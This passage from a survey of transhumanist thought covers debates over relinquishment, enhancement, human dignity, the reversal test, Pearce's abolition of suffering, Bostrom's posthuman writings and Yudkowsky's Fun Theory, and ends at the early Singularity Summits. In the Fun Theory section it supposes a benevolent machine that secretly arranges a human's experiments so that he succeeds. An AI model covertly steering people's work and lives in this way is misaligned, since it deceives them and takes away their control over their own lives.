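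He concluded that people should practise "relinquishment", meaning they should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same.

Joy also doubted that people would remain human if they moved their minds into machines. Moravec had called robots our children, but Joy thought that they would be "in no sense" our children. He quoted Moravec's comparison of humans with the marsupials of South America, which almost all died out within a few thousand years of better-adapted mammals arriving from the north. Moravec had written that in a completely free market, robot industries would drive the prices of matter, energy and space so high that biological humans could not afford to live.

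Max More replied the following month in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He accused Joy of ignoring earlier work on the subject and called his thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic. Transhumanists commonly argued that if cautious people stopped their research, reckless people would continue, and the cautious would have no defence.

The political scientist Charles Rubin (2008), a critic of transhumanism, replied in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* that this argument shows that restraint is difficult, but not that it is impossible or undesirable. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have partly failed, yet few people want to put the plans for a bomb on the internet. Rubin also noted that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, wrote an editorial with Joy in 2005 opposing the decision to publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

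By then, both men accepted that some knowledge should stay secret but disagreed about how much. Transhumanists could also understand Joy's fear, since their Declaration had called extinction a tragedy. They found his remedy much harder to accept, because he wanted to restrict large areas of commercial research and admitted that this would require inspections on an unprecedented scale.

### What people might lose without limits

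Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, would have objected to many enhancements even if they were perfectly safe. His essay *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, which appeared in the first issue of The New Atlantis in 2003, called the pursuit of perfection the deepest source of public anxiety about biotechnology. Kass opened the essay by proposing a toast to biomedical science, but he warned against its promise that we shall all be "ageless and blissful".

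Kass's case had two main premises. The first was that an achievement is valuable partly because a person earned it through her own effort and understanding, whereas a drug that makes her calm or brave requires neither. The second was that people take life seriously because it is short, and that knowing they will die gives them a reason to commit themselves to something and to raise the children who will replace them. Reviewing his 2002 book in Humanitas, one critic summarised the danger Kass saw as a "flattening of our souls", in which people pursue health at the expense of the moral and spiritual goods that give life meaning. The environmental writer Bill McKibben similarly argued that people already had enough.

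Kass feared that biotechnology could undermine "the highest and richest possibilities of human life". Huxley had described the aim of transhumanism in nearly the same words, so both men thought these possibilities mattered but disagreed about what they are.

The first premise is true of only some enhancements. A pill that made someone feel brave might replace the effort of becoming brave, but someone with a better memory would still have to study. The second premise is a psychological prediction that nobody can test yet, because nobody has lived for three hundred years in good health. People with more time might waste it, or they might begin projects that now take too long.

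Bostrom objected to revering what nature gives us. In his 2005 paper "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity", he pointed out that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, which people are right to refuse. Kass would have agreed about those diseases, but he then needed a way to distinguish a disease from a limit that is good for us. Ageing is a hard case because it kills people in much the same way as diseases do.

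### Designed children and equal dignity

In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas considered the freedom of children whose parents had chosen their genes. He assumed that a free person must be able to see herself as the author of her own life, and he thought she could do so only if no one else had designed her. A daughter can challenge the way her parents raised her and later reject it, but he thought she could not respond to their choice of her genes in the same way. He also thought that such a child could not regard her designers as her equals. He accepted genetic treatment to prevent serious illness, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would consent, but he rejected enhancement.

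In his 2005 paper, Bostrom answered a similar argument by the philosopher Hans Jonas. He reasoned that if parents do not choose a child's genes, chance determines them without regard for the child's welfare. He added that later generations would have better technology than ours and could make themselves less healthy or less intelligent if they wanted to. In an earlier paper, he had argued that health, intelligence and self-control open up more ways of living than they close off.

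This is a good reply where parents choose general abilities, which are useful whatever the child decides to do. It is weaker if they choose a talent for the violin because they want a violinist. Habermas could also object that the relationship between parent and child would be unequal even if the daughter liked her genes. But parents already have a great deal of power over their children, so he needed to show that choosing genes makes the relationship more unequal than years of compulsory violin lessons would.

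Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist and a member of Kass's council, feared for equality between adults. He argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that people have equal rights despite their differences in intelligence, beauty and strength because they share a human nature. He called this shared essence "Factor X" and defined it as all the typical human qualities together, rather than a single ability such as reason or language. If some people altered it in themselves or their children, he argued, nobody could be sure that everyone would still have equal rights, and the enhanced might claim more. In 2004 he called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. Joy had made a similar point in 2000, warning that splitting humanity into several unequal species would threaten the idea of equality on which democracy depends.

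The title of Bostrom's paper refers to this debate. He argued that people use "dignity" in two senses:

- *Dignity as moral status* is the right to be treated with basic respect, which nobody can lose and which everyone has equally.
- *Dignity as a quality* is a kind of worthiness or nobility. People have it to different degrees, and a person can lose it by behaving badly.

Kass feared that enhancement would degrade people, a worry about dignity as a personal quality. Bostrom replied that enhanced people could have more of this quality, since greater self-control or understanding would not make a person less noble. Fukuyama's fear concerned dignity as moral status. Bostrom observed that Western societies had gradually extended equal status to people they once excluded, such as women and slaves, without taking it away from those who already had it. He thought they could extend it to posthumans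 too.

That shows that humans could respect posthumans, but Fukuyama also asked whether posthumans would respect humans. Bostrom had addressed this in his FAQ, pointing out that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already kill or enslave the shortest 10 per cent, but do not. Rubin found the comparison bizarre, because the gap between a human and a posthuman would be far larger than a difference in height. He thought the way humans treat animals was a better guide to how posthumans would treat humans.

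If equal rights don't rest on shared human nature, they need another basis, and transhumanists usually proposed mental capacities, such as the ability to reason or to feel pain. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, considers a definition by the philosopher Joseph Vukov, who counts as a person any member of a kind that normally has some advanced cognitive capacity. Humans could recognise posthumans as persons on this definition, but Porter asks why posthumans would consider our capacities advanced if they were as far above us as we are above beetles. Bostrom could answer that equal status begins at a threshold, and that abilities beyond it make no moral difference. This answer is coherent, but humans would depend on much more powerful beings accepting it.

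### The reversal test

Other critics had practical worries, such as that cleverer people might be more easily bored or might invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, suspected that many of these judgements came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) cites a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent wanted to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent wanted to keep it, and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one.

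The reversal test applies to anyone who thinks that raising some quantity, such as average intelligence, would make the world worse. She should ask whether lowering it would also make the world worse. If so, she believes that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction does harm. Most levels are not local optima, so the present one is unlikely to be one by chance. She therefore needs to explain why it is, and if she cannot, she has reason to suspect that she is biased. The LessWrong page *reversal test* applies the same reasoning to lifespan: someone who thinks that longer lives would be bad should say whether shorter ones would be good.

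Bostrom and Ord also proposed a double reversal test and illustrated it with a poisoned water supply. Suppose, to add numbers to their example, that average intelligence is 100 on some scale and that a poison nobody can remove will reduce it to 95. Everyone takes a safe gene therapy that permanently adds five points, so the average stays at 100. Years later the poison disappears, and the average will rise to 105 unless somebody prevents it. Hardly anyone would poison the water again to keep the average at 100. If it is good to let the average rise to 105, a society whose water was never poisoned also has a good reason to take the therapy.

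There are legitimate ways to defend the present level, and Bostrom and Ord considered four:

- *Evolution may already have found the best level.* This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. But evolution selected for reproduction in a very different environment, and not for happiness or for reading and arithmetic.
- *Changing may cost too much.* The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement for this reason. But a society pays the cost of change once, and the benefits of greater intelligence would be permanent.
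- *The change may be too risky.* Greater intelligence would bring new risks but would also help people to deal with others, such as pandemics.
- *We may owe benefits only to people who will exist anyway.* Even so, those people could benefit from being more intelligent.

The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argued that Bostrom and Ord had missed a further way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

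The test works against someone who opposes a small, safe increase in intelligence but cannot say why. It is much weaker against Kass, Habermas and Fukuyama. Fukuyama's main concern was inequality, but everyone in the water example gets the therapy, so nobody falls behind. Bostrom and Ord considered only consequences and left open whether some actions are wrong regardless of their results, as Habermas believed. They also admitted in a footnote that the test gives a less definite answer when the change is very large, as becoming posthuman would be.

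### Too humanist, or not humanist enough

The literary scholar Katherine Hayles thought transhumanists were too faithful to humanism. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she examined the belief that a person is essentially a pattern of information. As Tirosh-Samuelson summarises it in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012), this belief implies that life in a biological body is an accident of history and that the body is a prosthesis people could exchange for another. Hayles objected that the belief preserves the humanist idea of the self as a free will that owns a body. She thought this idea had only ever suited people with enough wealth and leisure to see themselves that way. She wanted people to use the new technologies while accepting that they are bodies and will die.

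Her description closely fits the Transhumanist FAQ, which states that "it matters little" whether a mind runs on a silicon chip or in a brain, as long as it is conscious. Her objection is strongest against uploading and weaker against longevity medicine or genetic enhancement, where people would keep their biological bodies and devote great effort to them.

Rubin made nearly the opposite criticism, that transhumanists had abandoned humanism while still using its language. He argued that familiar goods depend on the kind of beings we are. Compassion is good because we live in separate bodies and can suffer, and we admire someone's wish to be a better person because becoming better is hard. If people could buy the improvement as an upgrade, there would be much less to admire. The FAQ had said that what matters is to be "humane" rather than human, but Rubin doubted that the humane qualities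 would keep their meaning in beings who no longer had human lives.

Rubin then argued that transhumanists could not say what goods would replace these, because they expected posthumans to be beyond our understanding. They praised choice and diversity instead. But a future with many kinds of posthuman and no humans would be diverse, and it could come about by choice. If enhancement is as attractive as transhumanists claim, he reasoned, nobody would have a good reason to remain human, and parents who refused it for their children might look neglectful. He concluded that transhumanists accepted human extinction and were close to nihilism.

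According to The New Atlantis, the transhumanist blogger Michael Anissimov credited Rubin's essay with spurring his thinking and conceded that some criticisms of transhumanism were valid. He still hoped that different kinds of people would get along. A writer for The New Atlantis replied that people get along despite their diversity because they are all human, and that nobody expects humans and insects to get along.

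Rubin was right that diversity cannot be the only value, because it does not distinguish between good and bad ways of living. But he used "extinction" for two different outcomes. In one, posthumans kill everyone else or leave them to starve. In the other, nobody dies, and people change themselves gradually until no one is human. Bostrom had rejected the first when he wrote that human beings are not disposable. The second harms someone only if the pressure to change is so great that people do not really choose, or if they lose something they would have wanted to keep. Both could happen, which is a reason to watch how people change, but neither shows that the change itself is nihilistic. More's rule that every belief must stay open to criticism does not lead to nihilism either, because a person can revise her moral beliefs without giving them all up.

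Hughes agreed that transhumanism had deep problems, but he traced them to the Enlightenment. In his 2010 paper "Contradictions from the Enlightenment Roots of Transhumanism", he argued that transhumanists belong to the Enlightenment tradition and have inherited its disputes. Enlightenment thinkers asked people to rely on reason, for example, but any reasoned proof that reason is reliable assumes its own conclusion. Many transhumanists were atheists who nevertheless looked forward to godlike intelligences. They defended individual freedom, although the science they trusted gave them grounds to doubt that a single, lasting self exists.

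The political contradiction was the most serious for a movement that expected superintelligence. Marginal Revolution's *Critique of transhumanism* (2010) quotes a passage, almost certainly by Hughes, in which the writer accepts that most transhumanists are liberal democrats but warns that their faith in "governance by reason" can also justify technocratic rule. The writer adds that even libertarian transhumanists repeat old arguments for totalitarianism when they hope that benign superintelligent beings will govern us because they know our interests better than we do. Coherent extrapolated volition is open to this objection, although Yudkowsky's aims for it were liberal. He wanted it to count everyone's wishes and eventually give way to people's own decisions.

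### Facts, values and the word "humanism"

Evidence could settle or narrow some of these disputes. Joy and More disagreed about whether governments could enforce relinquishment. Kass relied on predictions about how people would feel if they had centuries to live, and Habermas on predictions about how they would feel if their parents had chosen their genes. Bostrom and Rubin disagreed about how enhanced people would treat everyone else. These last four had no direct evidence, because the people they described did not exist.

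Other disagreements could not be settled by any amount of evidence. Even if ageless people turned out to be cheerful and hard-working, Kass could still consider their lives less noble than ours, and Hayles could still value accepting death over escaping it. Fukuyama and Bostrom disagreed about what gives people equal rights, a question no experiment can answer. Rationally Speaking (2010), a blog on science and philosophy, defended Fukuyama by arguing that improving people's lives through medicine differs fundamentally from permanently and radically altering their genes. Yudkowsky would have said that only the benefit matters, not the method, so he and Fukuyama's defender could have agreed on every fact about a treatment and still disagreed about whether to use it.

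The rest of the dispute was about what "humanism" means. Porter notes that transhumanists and their commentators use the word loosely, blurring the difference between humanist traditions and the Enlightenment. He adds that transhumanists had an obvious motive to claim respectable ancestors, since doing so might reassure bioconservatives. A writer for The New Atlantis accepted their "humanism" only as a celebration of human power. If humanism means loyalty to human nature as it is now, it excludes transhumanists, but it also excludes Huxley, who wanted man to transcend himself.

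If humanism means an ethics of human well-being and reason, Bostrom's plan to offer enhancement to everyone alive is humanist. Many of his critics' arguments are humanist too, because Kass and Fukuyama defended human flourishing and equality without relying on scripture. Minsky's hope that robots would inherit the Earth is harder to call humanist, since he cared most that intelligence should continue.

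## Descriptions of a good posthuman life, 1995–2009

Rubin complained that transhumanists could not say what would be good about posthuman life. That is fair to the Declaration, which is mostly about capacities and freedoms, but less fair to three writers who tried to describe the life itself. David Pearce wanted to abolish suffering in every animal that can feel it. Nick Bostrom imagined longer lives, larger minds and new kinds of feeling. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought people would also need difficult things to do and real control over their lives.

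An imaginary case helps show where they differ. Clara, a composer, can have a permanent treatment that will make her feel as happy at every moment as she did on the best day of her life. Machines will meet all her needs and already write better music than she does, so she will have nothing left to achieve.

### Pearce's gradients of bliss

Pearce (1995), in *The hedonistic imperative*, predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would eventually remove every unpleasant experience, mental or physical, from the living world. He outlined a biological programme in three stages:

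1. Increase the number of dopamine neurons in the brain's reward circuitry, and weaken the feedback that normally damps it.
2. Strengthen the action of serotonin, a chemical messenger associated with calm and well-being.
3. Use gene therapy to remove the genetic basis of suffering for good.

According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page, Pearce expected drugs to end suffering in the short term and perhaps genetic engineering to do so later. He included non-human animals from the start, unlike Max More, whose amendments to the human constitution were for individuals who chose them. Gazelles and their predators cannot make that choice, so people would have to redesign them without their consent.

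Pearce denied that everyone would end up like a contented addict. Unlike an animal in pain, an animal in uniform bliss would not learn that something is wrong or have any reason to act, even to eat. He therefore wanted what he called "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", which EA Forum's *David Pearce* contrasts with maximum pleasure regardless of circumstances.

Suppose Clara's feelings now range from −10 in agony to +10 in delight. Touching a hot stove drops her to −8, and she pulls her hand away. After Pearce's reforms, her feelings might range from +20 to +40. Touching the stove would lower her from +35 to +21, and playing a wrong chord would lower her from +35 to +33. She would still have a reason to move her hand and correct the chord, although her worst moments would be better than her best ones today.

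Pearce's scheme would preserve the information in pain, but it is less clear that it would preserve the urgency. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, so any replacement has to make a person act as fast as pain does. Nobody has shown that a drop from feeling wonderful to feeling very good would do that. Pearce could answer that reflexes and better warning systems might handle emergencies.

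Pearce also answered people who think emotional pain is indispensable. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* recalls that Charles Meigs, a nineteenth-century professor of obstetrics, opposed painless childbirth because he considered labour pains a "salutary and conservative manifestation of the life force". In 1847 a New York medical journal published the view that pain was vital to surgery. Pearce suggests that the defence of emotional pain may one day sound just as quaint. The comparison is a good reason to distrust confident claims that suffering is necessary, but it does not prove that grief is as useless as the pain of an amputation, since grief is partly a response to having loved someone.

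Pearce gave priority to reducing suffering because of his ethics. The interviewer Ludwig Raal, who leans towards classical utilitarianism, describes him as a negative utilitarian, meaning that he thinks reducing suffering matters more than adding happiness. This view gives him a strong reason to raise everyone's feelings above neutral, but much less reason to raise them from mild contentment to bliss. That further step also requires the classical view that more pleasure is better.

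### A letter from someone who does not exist yet

Bostrom tried to make readers want the posthuman future before he argued for it. In his *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom 2005), a posthuman writes to a present-day human, "I am one of your possible futures", and asks for help in coming to exist. The earliest surviving version is dated 31 December 2005. Bostrom published the letter in a journal in 2008 and was still revising it in 2020.

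The narrator of *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom 2008) asks the reader to remember a moment of great happiness, perhaps in love or in conversation with friends, and how quickly it gave way to ordinary life. He says that such a moment is no closer to his own life than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun. In the 2020 text, pleasure is so plentiful that posthumans sprinkle it in their tea. To reach that life, he says, people must learn to secure life against ageing and disease, expand cognition, and elevate well-being.

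The letter shares Pearce's aim, but its narrator warns that suffering has its roots deep in the brain, that all emotions have a function, and that "fools will build fools' paradises". He advises people to go easy on this work until they are wiser. He offers no blueprint or timetable, and says that Utopia is neither a place nor a form of social organisation. Bostrom's Utopia is a way of being alive, unlike Extropia, which was mostly a set of rules for a society.

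The letter's argument is awkward because its only witness is someone Bostrom made up, and a happy posthuman would recommend his life whether or not humans ought to want it. But the letter appeals effectively to experiences readers have already had. Anyone who remembers an afternoon far better than most has some reason to think that ordinary life is not the best possible.

### Three capacities

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) made the case as a conventional philosophical argument. It defined a posthuman as a being with at least one of three general capacities far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. The three are healthspan, which is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive; cognition, which includes memory, reasoning and the appreciation of music and humour; and emotion, which is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond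 appropriately to events and other people.

Bostrom's conclusion is easier to accept because he requires only one posthuman capacity. A woman who is fit at 300 and otherwise like her neighbours counts as posthuman, and many people who would refuse to join one of Bernal's compound minds might be glad to be her. Bostrom set aside whether posthumans are feasible, what they would cost and how they would affect society. He argued only that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most people to become posthuman.

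Much of Bostrom's evidence concerns what people already want. In one survey, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent of them said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. Bostrom suspected that people saw the first question as a chance to show that they had come to terms with death, and the second as more of a practical choice. A simpler explanation is that the healthy habits in the second question may have made them picture a healthier old age. Either way, the 27 per cent figure is poor evidence that people do not want longer lives.

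Bostrom also cited a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41 per cent would not trade any of their remaining time for excellent health, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. Their relatives and other surrogates had expected them to give up more. Bostrom concluded that old people are better judges than young people of whether another year of life is worth having.

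He had less evidence on cognition. It seemed to him that gifted people are at least as eager to improve as others, and that gains in ability therefore do not become less rewarding as ability grows. He thought a talented musician alone in a cell with an instrument would probably practise more than an untalented one. He admitted in a footnote that the causation might run the other way, with people who badly want to be musical practising enough to become so.

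He argued by analogy that adults may be unable to appreciate feelings that no human brain can yet produce, just as a young child cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. He also suggested that very happy minds might use differences in pleasure to guide their behavior, as humans use pleasure and pain. He cited Pearce for this idea, which is direct evidence that Pearce influenced this part of his picture.

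Bostrom also used a parable to illustrate his earlier argument that some of the lives that humans cannot live may be extremely valuable. A tribe has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and reasons that such a large country probably contains something valuable. By the same reasoning, the country probably also contains deserts worse than anywhere in the valley, so the tribe would want to hear from scouts before moving.

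### Steps that a person would welcome

Bostrom described how becoming posthuman might feel. At first your knee stops hurting, difficult books begin to make sense, and you hear layers in music that you had never noticed. Instead of watching four hours of television a day, you play in a jazz band and work on your first novel. These changes are still within the human range, but on your 170th birthday you are stronger than ever. You listen to music that is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak", speak a language that has grown out of English, and belong to an organisation that reduces the suffering of wild animals.

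The person in Bostrom's story never has to accept something she would hate. But one early change is less comfortable than he seems to have intended. She stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football, and finds new friends to discuss more significant things with. Bostrom says that her life has improved "by any reasonable criteria". Her old friends might disagree, and she might have disagreed too a year earlier, if she cared about being loyal to them.

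He knew that a change could be good in general and still bad for the person who undergoes it. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Joe Bloggs, but if Bloggs had to lose his memories, aims and personality to turn into Haydn, there would be no Bloggs left to benefit. Bostrom now expanded his earlier remarks on identity into seven conditions under which it is safest:

- She gains or improves capacities without losing old ones.
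- The change is gradual.
- She chooses each step freely and competently.
- She can still use her old capacities from time to time.
- She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires.
- She keeps many of her relationships.
- The change fits the story she tells about her life.

The lost friends in the pub put some strain on the sixth of these, though Bostrom did not require that every condition hold completely.

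He defended the process by comparing it with growing up. An adult has far greater abilities than she had as an infant, remembers almost nothing of her infancy, and cannot learn a new language without an accent as a small child can. Nobody thinks it a misfortune that she grew up. The bioethicist Walter Glannon had argued that a person could not remain the same person over 200 years because memories and plans do not reach so far. He replied with the same comparison, arguing that if this made a long life undesirable, it would also be undesirable for toddlers to become adults.

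The comparison with a toddler growing up shows that a profound change need not be a disaster. But adults have many more settled commitments to betray than toddlers do. Bostrom allowed that becoming posthuman may be bad for a hypothetical Mr Bloggs if he is devoted to Mrs Bloggs and she dearly wants him not to do it. Bostrom regarded this as a special case, since better health and a better memory make most commitments easier to keep.

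### Yudkowsky's Fun Theory

In a series of blog posts in December 2008 and January 2009, Yudkowsky asked what people would do all day in a world without scarcity. He called the subject Fun Theory. LessWrong's *Fun theory* gives its purpose as keeping people's curiosity and love of learning while avoiding the boredom that might follow once stronger minds had exhausted every challenge. Yudkowsky (2009), in *31 Laws of Fun*, condensed the posts into advice for authors and futurists. These are some of the laws:

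- *Law 1.* Imagine a typical day, after people have had time to get used to their world. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he need never work again, but two months later he might not be enjoying it much.
- *Law 3.* Making a video game easier does not always make it better. Clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges.
- *Law 10.* Ask what people could do for themselves, with their own brains and bodies and with tools they understand. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and played their own music.
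- *Law 17.* Extra options can do harm. A way round a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who never takes it.
- *Law 24.* Mistakes should have proportionate penalties. Someone who touches a hot stove might get a blister, but nobody should spend a lifetime in a wheelchair for glancing away for two seconds.

Several of these laws conflict with Pearce's and Bostrom's views. In law 17 Yudkowsky warned against assuming that a future must be good if people are free to choose, whereas Bostrom had made that freedom his measure of progress. In law 23 he advised changing the environment before changing minds, and preferring small changes in minds to big ones, whereas Pearce proposed to start with the brain's reward system. Yudkowsky was cautious about pain. He described one future with more joy than sorrow and another with no pain at all, and ruled out the second only for fiction,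 because a story needs something to go wrong.

Novelty is especially important in the theory. MinibearRex (2013), a reader who reposted a summary of "In Praise of Boredom", noted that nobody wants to become bored with breathing or thinking, but people do want to become bored with playing one level of one game for ever, and changing the colour of the pixels should not be enough to keep them interested. Yudkowsky thought that a new experience should preferably teach a person something, so people should become cleverer as they use up what they can learn, though slowly enough to absorb each gain.

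Yudkowsky's laws rest on introspection, guesses about evolution and a good deal of science fiction. Many people are happy to play the same card game with the same friends for fifty years, which seems to count against the law that a good life needs novelty. Yudkowsky could reply that each evening is different because the friends are, and that other people are among the most complicated things anyone deals with. If so, almost every human life has novelty, and the law excludes only fairly extreme cases. Those cases still matter if people can one day edit their own capacity for boredom.

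### Living beside kindly gods

Yudkowsky also thought that people could be safe, healthy and free from want and still lose something important to well-meaning machines. His example was the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels, where humans do as they please but vastly intelligent artificial Minds look after them and make most of the decisions that matter. In Yudkowsky's terms, gods take away a human protagonist's status as the main character, and he thought this was probably as bad in life as in fiction.

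Suppose Clara's brother spends twenty years on a vaccine while a machine that could design it in an afternoon sits idle. He may enjoy the chemistry, but he can no longer think that the patients need him. If the machine secretly arranges his experiments so that he succeeds, his position is worse, because even the success is not really his.

Yudkowsky proposed remedies in Laws 13 and 14. One was that the world could run on stable rules with nobody steering individual lives, an idea he had put forward alongside coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. People could also change emotionally so that they did not mind being unnecessary, or the gods could stay "way off their playing field". He thought it was probably possible to build powerful AIs that were neither conscious nor meddlesome.

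It is hard to decide how much a machine should leave to humans. If it could cure a child's leukaemia but leaves the disease to human doctors, the child dies to protect somebody's sense of purpose. Yudkowsky cannot have wanted that, because he wanted to eliminate pointless and disproportionate harm. But people have found many of their best reasons for acting in work on vaccines, famine and war, so even a machine that removed only the harms too terrible to leave alone would also remove most of those reasons.

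### Why losing one value might spoil the rest

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, drew the consequence for AI. He claimed that any future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagined three minds, each with nearly all of human value and one omission:

- A mind without boredom finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time.
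- A mind that values certain feelings, but does not care whether they are about anything real, feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither.
- A mind that values everything except conscious experience makes real discoveries, but there is nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was not sure that such a mind was possible.

Yudkowsky expected readers to object that he was being provincial, and that strange minds might find great value in goals of their own. He had believed this himself when he trusted the "Powers" in 1996, and Minsky had said much the same about our mind children. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a galaxy full of incomprehensible beings with pleasures he could not share, and that he thought the future would look like this if things went right. But the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and a machine whose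 only goal is to make paperclips does not have it.

Another objection is that any successful mind would get bored, because exploring is useful. Yudkowsky answers by distinguishing between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. A machine that makes paperclips might test a thousand methods, pick the best, and use it from then on, because further searching would use more resources than it saved. Humans want novelty for its own sake, so they keep wanting new music after they have found a piece they love. Rivals and changing conditions might force the machine to keep exploring for longer than Yudkowsky supposed, but it would still explore only to find better ways to make paperclips.

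The three cases show convincingly that a future can lose nearly everything of value when one component is left out. They are weaker evidence of how likely that is, because in each case the component is missing altogether and one mind controls the whole future. A mind with a slightly weaker taste for novelty than ours, or one that shared the world with many others, might produce a future that people would find odd and a bit dull but well worth having. Yudkowsky accepted that not every loss would ruin the future. He based his claim of "very high probability" on about three-quarters of his earlier posts, which he did not summarise.

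### What Clara should do

All three writers would tell Clara to refuse the treatment as it stands, though Pearce has the most trouble explaining why. He would object that constant pleasure carries no information, and would offer her a life in which good chords felt better than bad ones. But she does not need the information, because the machines keep her safe and fed and nobody depends on her chords. If feelings are all that matter, and she no longer needs them to guide her actions, then uniform bliss is as good as pleasure that varies around the same average.

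Bostrom's definition of emotional capacity includes responding appropriately to events, so a woman who feels as happy at her brother's funeral as at his wedding has lost some of that capacity, whatever her mood. Yudkowsky would object to the treatment even if it made her feel exactly as though she were composing music, because she would not be producing any.

Clara feels wonderful at every moment, so the objection most people think of, that she would get bored, is mistaken. Yudkowsky's version of the objection survives because he does not treat boredom only as an unpleasant feeling. He thinks a life of endless repetition is poorer whether or not the person minds, so a treatment that stops her minding removes the warning and leaves the problem. Someone who thinks that only feelings count will see no problem, and it is hard to imagine an argument that would change either side's mind.

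Whether a change in mood makes someone lose their identity depends on what else changes. Doctors who lift a long depression change a patient's mood completely, and her family usually say they have her back. If Clara kept her memories, friends and interests and was simply happier, Bostrom's conditions would largely hold. If she stopped caring about music because not caring felt just as good, she would lose one of the desires that made her Clara. The loss would be just as great if she took the treatment in small doses, though it would be harder to notice.

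As for meaning, the EA Forum post *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom* argues that each advance removes frictions that once gave life its shape. This treats suffering and difficulty as the same thing, but writing a quartet is difficult and Clara could enjoy every minute of it. In 2008, Bostrom answered a similar worry by saying that people who found their old challenges too easy could take on harder ones, and that someone who has learned to love Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song. His answer assumes that there are harder things worth doing, but Clara's machines have already done them.

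### Bostrom's later answer

Bostrom returned to this in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), which takes the form of a week of lectures by a fictional version of himself. He supposes that people have avoided catastrophe, governed themselves decently and developed nearly every technology that physics allows. Machines then do all the paid work, and many unpaid activities also lose their practical purpose. A pill could keep people fit without exercise, an implant could give them knowledge without study, and a robot might be better at bringing up their children. Bostrom calls this condition deep redundancy.

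His defence has five layers, each giving Clara something that the treatment leaves out or only partly supplies. The innermost is pleasure, which he does not look down on. The second is the texture of experience, since she could take pleasure in beauty or understanding instead of feeling a pleasure with no particular content. The third is doing things for their own sake. The fourth is artificial purpose, which means adopting goals that by definition require her own effort. Golfers do this when they aim to get the ball into the hole using only a club. Similarly, if Clara's goal is to write a quartet herself, a machine can't achieve it for her, even by writing a better one.

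The last layer is other people, because traditions, promises and the wishes of friends can create tasks that only a particular person can perform. If Clara's granddaughter wants a song from her grandmother, a better song from a machine would not satisfy her. The narrator of the 2020 *Letter* hints at this by attributing imperfection in Utopia to the way posthumans honour "the traditions and wishes of the past" and their old commitments.

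Most of Clara's purposes were already artificial, even if such purposes can look like a game people play to distract themselves. Nobody needed another quartet to survive. Her brother's case is different, because he wanted to save lives, and no agreement among friends can make a vaccine necessary again. Yudkowsky recognized this in law 30, writing that a truly good world "will run low on victims to be rescued", leaving people to care about friends, truth and common projects. The brother would lose the work that gave his life direction, though he would hardly want the disease back to recover it.

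## The Singularity Summits and their talks, 2006–2012

While Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about what a good posthuman life would be like, the Singularity Institute started a public conference, the Singularity Summit. Inventors, AI researchers, investors and a few critics discussed what smarter-than-human machines would do to the world. Several speakers said or implied what they would count as a good outcome, and their answers differed widely.

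### Founders, sponsors and audiences

According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the Institute founded the conference in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder who ran a hedge fund. Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the first Summit, a free one-day event at the university, on 13 May 2006. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, a press release that Yudkowsky (2006) sent to the Extropians' list, names six co-sponsors: the Institute, Thiel's fund Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website, a design studio called MINE, the Stanford Transhumanist Association and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics. It does not give the amount each sponsor contributed.

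Admission cost $50 in 2007, according to the announcement *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007). The Summit grew into a two-day event with about 25 speakers and often more than 800 people. It took place in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008, then alternated between there and New York until the Institute sold it to Singularity University, a training company Kurzweil had co-founded.

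Forbes (2009) reported that two hedge-fund managers had flown from London for the weekend because they considered the singularity vital to their long-term investments. The magazine also interviewed Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had chosen not to attend. He doubted that many technical people took the idea seriously and said that nobody was close to building an AI comparable to a human.

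### Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*

Kurzweil gave the keynote at Stanford less than a year after publishing *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the bestseller that brought the idea to a wide public. His argument rests on what he called the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of technology to build the next, so a technology's power tends to multiply by a fairly constant factor instead of rising by a constant amount. Adding one to a quantity thirty times raises it by 30, but doubling it thirty times multiplies it by about a billion. He thought most people underestimate future progress because they expect it to continue by constant amounts.

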